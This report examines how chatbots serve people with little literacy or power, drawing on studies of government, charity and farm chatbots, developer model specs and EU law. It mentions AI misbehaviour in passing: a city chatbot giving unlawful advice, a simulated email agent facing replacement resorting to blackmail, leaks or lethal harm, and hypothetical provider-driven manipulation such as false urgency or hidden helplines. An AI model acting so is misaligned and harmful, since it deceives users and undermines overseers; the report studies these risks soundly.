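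All 15 people got a list of programmes from Prabodhini, taking 49 seconds on average. Only nine got one from myScheme, taking 118 seconds on average. Each of those nine was faster with Prabodhini, and they averaged 44 seconds.

It is less clear why the other six could not use myScheme. Chaitra C R and colleagues attribute this to language, since the app offers only English and Hindi and most participants spoke Telugu. But one of the six spoke Hindi, and all three participants with no formal schooling were among the six. Poor reading may have stopped some of them as much as language did. Researchers would have to compare Prabodhini with a Telugu version of the form to separate the two effects.

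The comparison also stopped timing people as soon as a list of programmes appeared. Five people got their list from Prabodhini within five seconds, which is hardly enough time to describe their circumstances, and the study reports no score for whether the programmes suited them. Only two people went on to check whether they were eligible or how to apply. Thirteen of the 15 said they would rather use Prabodhini frequently, which is good evidence that they found it easier, but not that they understood its answers.

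All the participants had some experience with smartphones, and eight had at least ten years of schooling. When the synthetic voice was hard to follow, the written transcript helped only people who could read it.

Jugalbandi is an earlier Indian service that people use through WhatsApp. Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access* explains how it handles a voice message. One model turns the speech into text and another translates it into English. A GPT model then finds the relevant programme and answers in English, and the system translates the answer back and reads it aloud. A mistake at any step can spoil the result. If each of the five steps were right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would be right only 77% of the time.

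At the time of Microsoft's account, the Jugalbandi chatbot covered 10 of India's 22 official languages and 171 of about 20,000 government programmes (less than 1%). A villager who is told that the chatbot found nothing may conclude that no help is available, so the chatbot should tell users how few programmes it covers.

The evidence that Jugalbandi helped anyone consists of anecdotes from the company that supplies one of its models. A first-year university student typed a question about scholarships in Hindi, applied for one and was still waiting to hear back. A 26-year-old farmer used the chatbot to look up financial aid for other farmers. Neither story shows that someone who can't read used the chatbot alone, or that anyone received money.

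Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot from India's agriculture ministry, answers questions about PM-KISAN, a programme that pays cash to farmers who own land. Farmers can speak or type in 11 languages, and it can look up their records to explain why a payment hasn't arrived. By April 2025 it was handling over 20,000 queries a day and had answered 9.2 million in total, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants.

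But a farmer whose payment is late may ask five times, so problems with payments could raise the number of queries. Apolitical also reports that the chatbot has served over 290,000 farmers. If both totals cover the same period, each farmer asked about 32 questions on average. Some users may be middlemen asking on behalf of many farmers, or the two figures may count different things. To show a benefit, the ministry would have to report how many missing payments arrived after farmers asked about them, and whether farmers made fewer trips to an office.

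### City and federal chatbots in the United States

Since 2023, people have been able to use a chatbot to report problems such as potholes and leaking hydrants to Atlanta's 311 service. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 144 comments from the chatbot's users and interviews with 16 people. One user with a broken sidewalk had to report it as a street problem. When the chatbot asked which city the problem was in, all the interviewees were confused and entered "Atlanta", a name many people use for the whole metropolitan area, which contains 140 municipalities. The chatbot matched keywords and didn't use a modern language model, so these problems are weak evidence about current assistants.

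The study's interviewees were mostly people with an interest in local affairs, and 11 of them had used 311 more than five times. People less used to technology appear in the study only indirectly. One interviewee often gets texts from neighbours who want a problem reported for them. The city's records would presumably count the interviewee as the user, although the neighbours have the problem and lack the skill to report it.

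Those records can also mislead. A city official told the researchers that the system automatically closes cases from the chatbot after a deadline, even if nobody has fixed the problem. A provider that treated closed cases as successes would reward the chatbot even when a reported pothole had not been repaired.

Jo and colleagues studied applicants to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food. They gave GPT-4o a SNAP policy manual and let ten people who had each had an application rejected at least once question it during video interviews. The researchers warned them that the assistant could be wrong, but five accepted its answers without further checking.

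The applicants came from a Reddit forum about food benefits. Nine of the ten had degrees, and on average they rated their own digital literacy at 4 out of 5. If half of such a group doesn't check, a warning may well work no better for beginners, though the sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

The interviews are more informative about people with little power. One applicant expected to feel less watched by an AI system than by a caseworker, but feared it would be more likely to turn people down. Another would have trusted an assistant from a university or local food bank more than one from the government, while a third felt safer with an official web address. People may therefore tell the same assistant different things depending on who provides it.

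A government chatbot's wrong answers can also harm people who never used it. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to explain local rules to business owners. In March 2024 the news outlet The Markup reported that the chatbot wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. A landlord might have been satisfied with the answer about vouchers, so a survey of users could have missed the harm to tenants. In January 2026 the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut the chatbot down.

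The US federal government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, quotes the promise to turn "29,000 websites into one". America.gov is easier to access than GOV.UK Chat. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, explains that users need no account and don't have to identify themselves. They can speak in English, Spanish or French, or upload an official letter and ask about it. Voice input would help someone like the building worker, and anonymity someone like the engineer. For now America.gov only provides information, with a warning to double-check it, but the government plans to add forms, applications and renewals in 2027.

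An executive order already requires US agencies to integrate many of their services with America.gov (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*). In Britain, one aim of GOV.UK Chat is to reduce demand on helplines, which receive more than 100,000 calls a day. That could shorten the wait for people who need to phone. But if governments cut helpline staff before they know whether beginners can use the chatbot, people who need to phone will lose the help that works for them.

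America.gov also shows the limits of checking an answer against an official source. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions and reported both right and wrong answers. The chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. runs. A user who follows the links can find out whether the chatbot reported an agency's position correctly, but not whether the agency is right.

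The provider's position can also change quickly. The US government's chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election, but within two days it had stopped answering some political questions, though it still contradicted other claims of his (The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026). This led to speculation that the administration had interfered. Journalists noticed the change because they were asking the same questions repeatedly, but a person who asks once about a benefit would not know that the answer had been different the day before.

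### Did anyone receive a benefit?

None of these studies followed users long enough to find out.

| Study | Who took part | Who was missing or not identified | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat pilots | People able to join an online trial | People who are offline; reading ability not reported | Accuracy, answer rate and satisfaction |
| LITRG's tests | Tax specialists | Taxpayers on low incomes | Accuracy |
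| myScheme and Prabodhini | 15 campus workers | People new to smartphones | Time to get a list, and preference |
| Atlanta's 311 chatbot | Its users and 16 interviewees | People who ask neighbours to report for them | Complaints and opinions |
| SNAP assistant | 10 people from Reddit | People with little schooling or digital skill | Trust and expectations |

A trial of whether a chatbot helps people get benefits would not need to be very large. Suppose half of the eligible people who contact an office normally get a benefit, and the office hopes a chatbot will raise this to 60%. The office could randomly offer some people the chatbot and the rest the usual service, then compare how many in each group are receiving the benefit three months later. With about 390 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size. GOV.UK Chat's web pilot had 13 times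 as many users as this trial would need.

Recruiting the right people and finding out what happened to them would be harder. Recruiting in the office's waiting room or on its phone line would reach people who never join online trials. The office would also have to contact people who gave up. GOV.UK Chat tells people not to share personal information and filters out what they do share. This protects users who are wary of the government but makes it difficult to link a conversation to a later payment, so participants would have to agree to a follow-up call.

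Some Indian projects are moving in this direction. FormBharo, the phone agent for mothers, is meant to enrol people as well as inform them, but its published test used scripted calls. IDinsight's *Benefits AI* describes a pilot in which village workers use an app to check which of 12 programmes a family qualifies for. The aim is to learn whether more families then enrol, including those who never use the app themselves.

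## Does an open chatbot, a restricted one or a human helper serve these users best?

From November 2025, the charity GiveDirectly offered people in rural Rwanda a chatbot based on ChatGPT, alongside its usual one-off payment of about $1,000. The chatbot ran on WhatsApp, which most of them already used. Unlike the restricted GOV.UK Chat, it was an open chatbot that they could ask almost anything.

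By April 2026, 832 recipients had sent 21,169 messages, voice notes, photos and menu choices, or about 25 each, according to GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026). GiveDirectly had expected questions about the payments, how to spend them and how to start a business. Recipients did ask about these, but soon moved on to quarrels with a spouse, sick children and which neighbours to trust. One asked, "Why does my child cough at night?" GiveDirectly doesn't report how many questions concerned each subject, so the examples show the range of questions but not which worries were most common.

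A chatbot limited to the cash programme would not have answered those questions. In some of these villages, the nearest clinic, business adviser or legal aid office is hours away and closed in the evening, when many people had time to write. "The robots work at night," one recipient said in a focus group. GiveDirectly also thinks people confided in the chatbot because it isn't human and wouldn't judge them.

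People who read poorly probably got less out of the chatbot, because many of them rely on voice notes and the voice feature was slow and unreliable. The chatbot's Kinyarwanda was inconsistent, and it had far more information about Kigali, the capital, than about the villages where recipients look for markets and services. An ordinary phone line might have reached more people who read poorly. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes farm-advice projects in which phone lines proved indispensable for reaching groups such as women and older farmers.

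The chatbot was also less private than it felt. GiveDirectly's staff review conversations to improve the tool and watch for danger. GiveDirectly tells people this when they enrol, makes clear that using the chatbot doesn't affect their payments, and anonymises the data before analysing it. But its call centre can contact a user whose messages suggest danger, so someone must be able to identify the sender. A recipient still waiting for her $1,000 might sensibly avoid mentioning plans she thinks GiveDirectly would dislike, which is a milder form of the engineer's problem at the reception office.

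On the most dangerous topics, such as self-harm and abuse, the chatbot gives no advice and tells the user to phone the call centre. This prevents some harmful answers, but a woman who writes about a violent husband late at night gets help only if the call centre is open and she can talk without being overheard.

No one has yet measured whether the chatbot made anyone better off. GiveDirectly told a reader that the first phase looked only at whether people could use the chatbot and what they used it for. It is now comparing different instructions for the chatbot, and then plans to compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot. GiveDirectly has promised not to expand the service unless people's economic situation improves. It describes a farmer, Latifah, whose profits rose from $5 to $30 a week, but she had also invested $300 in her farm and acquired a smartphone, so it is impossible to tell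 from her case what the chatbot contributed.

### What a restricted chatbot gains and loses

The best argument for restricting a chatbot is that someone can check its content in advance. Pezego, an app for farmers in Ghana, uses a language model to draft pest advice, then checks the draft against a database of permitted pesticides, doses and crop stages. This check matters because a farmer can't undo spraying a banned chemical. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the app on 1,240 simulated pest reports. A small model alone followed all the rules in 62% of cases, compared with 94% for the full system. The largest single gain, from 71% to 83%, came from having the model use the pesticide database instead of searching ordinary documents. Another AI model graded the answers, so the exact figures may be off, but the gap is wide.

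Restriction also makes it clearer who is responsible. If a chatbot that draws only on ministry-approved pages gives a wrong answer, the ministry can find out whether the page was wrong or the chatbot misread it, and fix the fault. GiveDirectly, by contrast, has backed advice on coughs and marriages, subjects on which a cash charity has no special expertise.

With a restricted chatbot, the provider decides what people may ask. GiveDirectly tested an open chatbot partly because it believes that people living in poverty know best what they need. By that reasoning, giving poor farmers a chatbot that answers only farming questions treats them as if they had no other concerns, while richer people can ask ChatGPT whatever they like.

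This charge is fair when a provider paternalistically assumes that poor people couldn't handle the answers. It is less fair when the provider has not checked any content on other subjects. A vet who won't treat a child is not insulting the parents. But the vet should tell them where to find a doctor, and the refusal does more harm if there is no doctor nearby.

The best choice also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose people ask 100 questions, 60 of them on approved topics. A restricted chatbot answers those 60, gets 57 right and declines the other 40. An open one answers all 100 and gets 80 right. The open chatbot gives 23 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, so it does more good overall if the harm from an average wrong answer is less than about 1.35 times the benefit of an average right one. That is plausible for questions about where to sell cabbages, but not about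 how much pesticide to mix.

### The same advice, different results

Checked content is less useful when a question has no single right answer, as with most business decisions. In a 2023 trial, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4, and gave the rest standard business guides. The version published in Management Science, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had performed below the median did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those above it may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the gain is weaker than for the loss, and falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

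Weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The assistant gave three to five suggestions at a time. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, weaker performers more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising. Stronger performers chose ideas that suited their own business, such as backup power for blackouts or gaming accessories for an internet café. Cutting prices is easy to understand and do, but it can ruin a barely profitable business.

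These entrepreneurs did not have low literacy. Their average age was 26, 53% had completed college and only 10% had never started it. More than a third already used ChatGPT every week, and Otis and colleagues found no clear difference between the assistant's effect on these users and its effect on the rest. So the trial is weak evidence about people who can't read, and it provides no evidence that experience with AI protects people from choosing badly.

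The trial shows that someone can lose money by following advice that sounds reasonable. Restricting the assistant to business would not have prevented this, because the harmful advice was about business. A list of five suggestions leaves the user to choose one, which is the hardest part. The assistant could first ask about costs and profit margins, or start by suggesting a change that is cheap to reverse, though the trial tested neither approach.

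### A caseworker in between

A human helper could go through the choice with the user, and might also catch the chatbot's mistakes. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested whether helpers catch such mistakes. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food benefit. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote these suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

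Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right. Those with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, got 76%. Even the worst chatbots, which were 53% to 73% accurate, raised the score by 8 percentage points. But the caseworkers' improvement began to lag once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80%. Those with a perfect chatbot got only 65% of the hard questions right, although copying every suggestion would have given them 100%.

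The caseworkers also followed bad suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues found that a wrong suggestion cut accuracy on easy questions from 75% to about 30%. Only four easy questions came with a wrong suggestion, so the true size of the fall is uncertain. The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04).

From these results, we can calculate how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps a caseworker. If the chatbot is right a fraction q of the time, caseworkers get 85q + 30(1 − q) percent of the easy questions right. This beats the 75% they manage alone only if q is above about 81%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each level of difficulty.

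| Questions | Caseworker alone | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Accuracy the chatbot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

A mediocre chatbot therefore helps caseworkers with questions they find hard but can do harm on questions they could already answer. The real chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right. It got 76% right on a sample rewritten as open questions, which are closer to what clients ask. It may well do better on easy questions, but its developers would have to test this separately.

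Caseworkers ignored many correct suggestions, but clients might not do better using a very accurate chatbot on their own. Bean and colleagues found that members of the public also missed much of the information medical chatbots could provide, partly because they didn't know which facts to mention. Clients would also have trouble reading the answers. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, found in a 14-week field pilot that the answers from Nava's chatbot required a 10th to 12th grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade. Someone like the building worker would need a person to explain them. About 65% of the caseworkers who had the chatbot used it, asking an average of 14 questions each, and they used it less as the pilot went on.

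### When the helper trusts the chatbot

Many people who can't read will encounter AI through a helper's phone. In India, about a million community health workers known as ASHAs visit households to advise on pregnancy, vaccination and contraception, and they receive only a few weeks of training. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a restricted chatbot that answers ASHAs' questions from material selected by doctors. When the chatbot finds no answer, it replies that it doesn't know and forwards the question to the nurse-midwives who supervise the ASHAs.

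During a 107-day trial in Rajasthan, 20 ASHAs sent the chatbot 1,761 messages. They typed 251, recorded 470 by voice and sent the other 1,040 by tapping a question the chatbot suggested, which many found easier than thinking of their own. They liked being able to ask basic questions without being scolded. One had mixed up two babies' vaccines in a crowded room and hadn't wanted to tell a supervisor. At first the ASHAs tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer, but they checked it less as they came to trust it. When its answer differed from a nurse-midwife's, they tended to believe the chatbot, partly because the state government's health ministry backed it.

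That trust was often reasonable. Two doctors who reviewed samples of the chatbot's answers before the trial rated them about 94% and 85% accurate. The most active user rejected two answers because they contradicted what she believed, and the chatbot was right both times. But Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which ASHAs often treated AI as infallible, and Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, warn that health workers may defer to AI and discount their own expertise. If an ASHA passes on a wrong answer, the family hears it from a neighbour they know, so they have even less reason to doubt it.

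The human backup hardly worked. The chatbot couldn't answer 264 medical questions, and at least three nurse-midwives had to agree on an answer before it sent one. They agreed on only 19, after about 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere. The nurse-midwives were busy and got nothing for the extra work, and some were afraid of having their ignorance on record. Some ASHAs were also wary of records, and one wouldn't ask about domestic violence in case someone traced the question back to her.

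Helpers may also have aims of their own. Sehgal and colleagues arranged for an actor to phone 20 ASHAs, who are community health workers in India, as a woman with doubts about family planning. The ASHAs often responded by listing health risks, denying that there was a problem or promising help without saying what kind. Fewer discussed her concern or left the decision to her. India pays ASHAs for each sterilisation client they counsel and follow up, so they have a reason to persuade. After trying a chatbot meant for practising such conversations, several ASHAs suggested playing its voice to families. A woman who could question a chatbot herself might find out what the health worker had left out.

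Another way to combine people and AI is to have an expert check each answer before the user gets it. In Ghana, government farm officers review Pezego's drafts. Li and colleagues surveyed 36 maize farmers, who strongly agreed that knowing an officer had checked the advice made them trust it more. Their trust doesn't show that the advice improved, but the officers substantially changed 19 of 135 drafts (14%) during training sessions, mostly the choice or dose of pesticide.

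It is less clear that officers could keep this up. Those in the study supported an average of about 1,480 farmers each, though a few officers with very large numbers probably raise that figure. If every farmer sent one report a month and each report took five minutes to check, an officer would spend 123 hours a month checking them, most of a full-time job. Pezego could save officers time by reusing approved advice when the crop, pest and growth stage match, as they did in about 60% of the simulated reports. But the Los Angeles results suggest that an officer who approves drafts all day may stop noticing the bad ones.

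### Information or help with the form

*Take-up of Social Benefits* (Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, 2025) reports two nationwide experiments in France, neither involving AI, that tested whether people miss out on benefits because they lack information or because applying is too much trouble. Social services invited half of about 54,000 job seekers to a one-hour meeting with a social worker, in person or by phone. The social worker went through 15 benefits with each person and could start many of the applications on the spot. Attending raised the chance of receiving a new benefit within six months from about 29% to 37%.

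In the other experiment, 20,000 job seekers got an email with a link to an online simulator that calculated which benefits they could claim, and another 20,000 got no email. Of those who got the email, 18% completed a simulation straight away, and most of them learned that they qualified for at least one benefit. Yet the email had no detectable effect on how many people received benefits.

The contrast is weaker than these results suggest. The 29% applies to people who attended a meeting, and only 21% of those invited did. Among everyone invited, take-up rose by 7%. Castell and colleagues had only one measure for both experiments, the share of people receiving benefits. The invitation to a meeting raised it by 0.7 percentage points and the email by 0.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

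Other results are better evidence that help with applying matters more than information. The meetings worked for benefits whose applications the social worker could start, especially benefits with longer forms. They had no detectable effect on health benefits, which the social workers also discussed but people had to claim from another agency. A chatbot that only explains what people can claim resembles the French simulator. One that fills out the form with them, as FormBharo does for mothers in India, is closer to the meeting, though nobody has shown that it has the same effect.

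The meetings also tended to miss the people who needed them most. Castell and colleagues estimate that attending raised take-up of income benefits by 7 percentage points among people who came, and would have raised it by 19 points among those who didn't. Most meetings took place because a call centre had phoned people, up to three times each, rather than because people had responded to the letter. A chatbot that people have to open themselves would probably miss even more of those who most need help.

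### Which arrangement suits which risk

| What could go wrong | Arrangement that suits it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody planned for the person's everyday question | Open chatbot | A voice and language the person can use |
| A wrong dose, rule or deadline does lasting harm | Restricted chatbot with checked content | A quick way to reach a person when it has no answer |
| The person can't tell which advice suits them | Helper who knows their situation | Time to talk, and no stake in the choice |
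| The application is too difficult | Helper who can start it for them | Reaching people who don't come forward |
| The person is afraid of the provider | Chatbot or helper from another organisation | Records the provider can't see |

The evidence for the third row is the weakest, because the Kenyan trial showed the problem but didn't test a human adviser as the remedy.

A provider can combine these arrangements. An assistant could talk freely about markets and family quarrels, use only checked content for pesticides and benefit rules, and pass people to a caseworker when they want to apply for benefits. This would work only if someone answered promptly, so the provider should measure how long people wait for a human reply and how many give up. A count of referrals would not have shown that ASHABot's backup was mostly failing.

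The retired professor could manage well with an open chatbot once somebody has shown her that it can invent sources. The building worker could also use one for most of his questions, if it worked well in his language. But before he signs away his right to claim for later treatment, he needs help from a person who has read the accident report and has nothing to gain from his signature.

For the engineer, the provider of the help matters more than whether it comes from a person or a machine. An outside legal adviser would suit her better than a friendly caseworker at the reception office. So would an open chatbot that the office doesn't run, as long as it told her which decisions she could appeal and whom to contact.

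## Who should prevail when the provider, the family and the user want different things?

Other providers, like the engineer's reception office, may have aims that differ from their users'. A welfare office with too few staff wants fewer phone calls, so it might tell its assistant to give out the helpline number only to people who insist. A lender wants its assistant to sell loans. A relative can also have a stake, such as a husband who owns the phone his wife uses.

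The provider, the family and the user all have some fair claims. If an assistant handles the routine questions, people who need a caseworker spend less time on hold, and nobody expects a lender to advertise its rivals. But a user who can't go elsewhere has to live with whatever the provider and the family decide, so the limits of their claims matter.

| Who has a stake | What they can fairly expect | What goes too far |
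|---|---|---|
| Welfare office | The assistant answers routine questions and keeps to benefits | It hides the helpline or an appeal deadline |
| Lender | It describes only the lender's own loans | It invents a deadline, or calls a loan the cheapest when it isn't |
| Husband who owns the phone | He can use the assistant himself | It tells him what his wife asked |

### What developers' rules let a provider do

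OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that five values now underlie the rules, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so a provider's instructions still rank above a user's.

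In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) justified giving developers broad latitude by arguing that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive in an open market. Competition may restrain a shopping app, but it doesn't restrain a welfare office, which has no competitors.

OpenAI forbids anyone, including providers, to use its models for manipulation or targeted exclusion, or to undermine people's autonomy. Other commitments, such as easy access to safety-critical information, cover only OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI points out that people can always use those products instead. The engineer could ask ChatGPT about asylum law, but ChatGPT has no access to her interview date.

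Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, says Claude should treat a provider's instructions much as an employee treats those of a trusted manager, though not unconditionally. Claude should follow an unexplained restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. A provider may limit how Claude helps users but may not turn Claude against them.

The specification that researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University wrote for *SIGMA* has similar rules, but they adapted it partly from Anthropic's, so this is not independent agreement.

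| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | SIGMA's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and user disagree | The provider's instruction ranks higher | The provider's usually prevails | The provider's usually prevails |
| What a provider can't remove | Bans on manipulation, exclusion and undermining autonomy | Saying what it can't help with, emergency information, honesty about being an AI, and bans on manipulating users or acting illegally against them | Help the user urgently needs, and a ban on damaging deception |
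| Autonomy and wellbeing | Raise consequences the user may have missed, then leave the decision to the user | Respect the user's choices, but consider long-term flourishing as well as immediate wishes | Make risks clear, then respect the choice |
| Vulnerable users | Separate principles for ages 13 to 17 | Consider vulnerability when weighing harm | Weigh harm more heavily when users may be vulnerable |

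All three developers reject paternalism. Anthropic wants Claude to "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them" (quoted in The Decoder). OpenAI's new text warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted by Mowshowitz). SIGMA's specification calls withholding help on the assumption that a person can't handle it "both disrespectful and usually mistaken".

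The SIGMA rule about vulnerable users could undermine this if an assistant responds to vulnerability by saying less. The two rules are compatible if the extra caution changes how the assistant explains and confirms things, but not which facts it gives.

Suppose the welfare office has told its assistant to hold back the helpline number, and a mother asks why her benefit has stopped. Her case needs a caseworker. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant could probably follow the office's instruction, since it is unclear whether an unlisted phone number counts as exclusion. Under Anthropic's, it would at least have to tell her that it can't sort out her case, so that she can look for help elsewhere. Under SIGMA's, if she has no money for food, the assistant should give her the number despite the instruction, because she urgently needs the help.

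### Do these protections help someone who has never heard of them?

A ban on manipulation can protect a borrower who doesn't know the ban exists. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives false urgency as an example of manipulation, so if a lender tells Claude to pretend that an offer ends tonight, Claude should refuse whether or not the borrower has read the constitution.

Other protections depend on what the user does. Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but the retired professor may take the assistant for a clerk and never ask. Hearing "I can't help with that here" is useful to someone who knows where else to go, but it does little for the mother if only that office can restart her benefit.

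A model may also break its rules, and the user would have trouble noticing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SIGMA* shows that training on a written specification can greatly change behaviour. In simulations, a model acting as an email agent was about to be replaced, and the training reduced how often it turned to blackmail, leaks or lethal harm from 79.1% of cases to 3.8%. But none of the paper's four safety tests set a provider's instructions against a user's interests, so we can't tell from them whether the mother would get the number. An outside auditor could find out by running the assistant with the office's real instructions, posing as callers who have lost a benefit, and counting how often it tells them how to reach a person.

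OpenAI has written separate principles for only one vulnerability, age. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) bases them on developmental science. Similar rules for adults who can't read, or who depend on the provider, would require the assistant to guess which users they cover, so it would be safer to give every user the helpline number and the appeal deadline.

### Phones that belong to the household

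The developers' rankings of whose wishes should prevail don't include a husband. An assistant treats whoever is holding the phone as the user, so one that does what the user wants could read a wife's questions to her husband if he picks up her phone.

S, Deva and colleagues (2025), in *Who Has the Time?*, studied what women in underserved communities in Mumbai thought of health chatbots. They interviewed 23 women at home and held two focus groups with 15 others at a charity's centre. All 23 interviewees had access to WhatsApp, and 21 owned a smartphone.

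The women's actual access was more limited. Poonam, a mother of three, relied on her husband's phone and could use it only in the evening. Nisha had her own phone but struggled to read, so she depended on her niece and husband for help. Seema said that women living with in-laws need permission to go out, even to a doctor, and have to say where they are going and why. Women leaned forward and whispered when the interviewers asked about contraception.

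Few of the women knew what a chatbot was, though they liked the idea. Most preferred audio, which would help Nisha but which others can overhear. The women saw only a sample conversation, so their interest is weak evidence that they would use a real chatbot. One woman had only 10 to 15 minutes a day for her phone, while her child slept.

Women at the centre also spoke more freely than those at home, who were hesitant and distracted by children and relatives. S and colleagues think this may be because the centre felt safe, but the women there also saw its staff every day and had more reason to be interested because their children had disabilities. Even so, a provider that asks women at home what they want from a chatbot may never hear about contraception.

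### A question about contraception

Suppose a woman borrows her husband's phone for an hour each evening. She sends a health charity's chatbot a voice message asking how to delay another pregnancy, and says she doesn't want him to know.

Owning the phone gives him some say over who uses it, but none over her medical decisions. The assistant should answer her without asking whether he agrees or telling her to discuss it with him first. It should include facts that bear on secrecy. For instance, a contraceptive injection leaves nothing in the house to find, but it can change her periods, which he may notice. The assistant shouldn't assume that he is violent or would object, since she may just be embarrassed.

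The first line of a message may appear on a locked screen, so "Here is the information you asked for" is safer than "Your contraception options". Before it plays anything, the assistant should ask whether she can listen privately now. If she can't, it could give her a number to call from another phone. That number should handle children's health too, so that a record of the call doesn't reveal the subject. For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't send reminders about her next injection unless she asks for them and chooses the wording.

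Her own voice message is already in the chat. If there is a 5% chance each week that her husband scrolls back far enough to find it, the chance that he finds it within a year is about 93%. The assistant should therefore offer, aloud, to show her how to delete the conversation, and warn her that a backup may keep a copy and that an empty chat can look suspicious. She can judge better than the charity which risk is greater.

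The charity also has records, which it should keep to the minimum it needs. It should store the subject of her question separately from the phone number, which is her husband's. If he asks for all the data linked to his number, the charity shouldn't assume that all of it is about him. If staff may read her messages, as GiveDirectly's staff do in Rwanda, the assistant should tell her before she goes into detail.

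Memory creates another risk. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new Model Spec has a section on memories and earlier chats. According to Mowshowitz, it tells the model to adapt to the user's history without giving away private information. But on a shared phone, that history belongs to more than one person. If the husband opens the chatbot the next morning, even a helpful question such as "Did you decide about the injection?" would expose her. The rule-based version of *SIGMA* has a safer default, which tells the model not to use information from previous conversations unless an authorized person has asked for it.

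If her husband asks what she wanted, the assistant should reply that it doesn't discuss earlier conversations on this phone. It has to give everyone this answer, whether or not there was a conversation, because if it refused only when there was one, he could infer that there had been one. The drawback is that she has to explain her situation again each time.

### What EU law forbids

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system has the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. The ban took effect in February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

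A lender would probably break this rule if its assistant picked out people who were behind on their rent and pressed them into loans they couldn't repay. The lender needn't have intended the harm. But a regulator would have to show exploitation, distorted behaviour and significant harm, which is difficult when the assistant has only left out a cheaper option.

The provision also fits some of the users in this report better than others. It could cover the professor because of her age. The engineer's dependence on a reception office is plausibly a "specific social or economic situation", for which the Act's recitals give extreme poverty as an example. The provision doesn't list poor reading or inexperience with technology, so a lawyer would have to argue that the building worker's poor reading results from a disability or is part of his social situation.

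A welfare office may face a weaker penalty than a lender, because Article 99(8) of the EU AI Act lets each member state decide whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. The Act doesn't impose a deployer's obligations on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a husband who reads his wife's chats would face little risk of a penalty under it.

EU consumer law is older and covers selling with or without AI. Courts usually judge a sales practice by its effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) makes an exception for practices likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group of people who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably foresee this, courts must judge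 the practice by its effect on an average member of that group.

The list in Article 5(3) also omits poor reading skills and poverty. The European Commission's guidance, which doesn't bind courts, treats the list as open. An assistant that misled experienced and inexperienced customers alike would fall outside Article 5(3), though the directive's general rules against misleading practices could still apply.

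For people with little power, the rules on aggressive practices in Articles 8 and 9 are more useful. They cover undue influence, which Article 2(j) defines as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. These rules can apply even when the consumer isn't credulous or mistaken, so a landlord who pushed his tenants into buying insurance through his own assistant could be breaking them.

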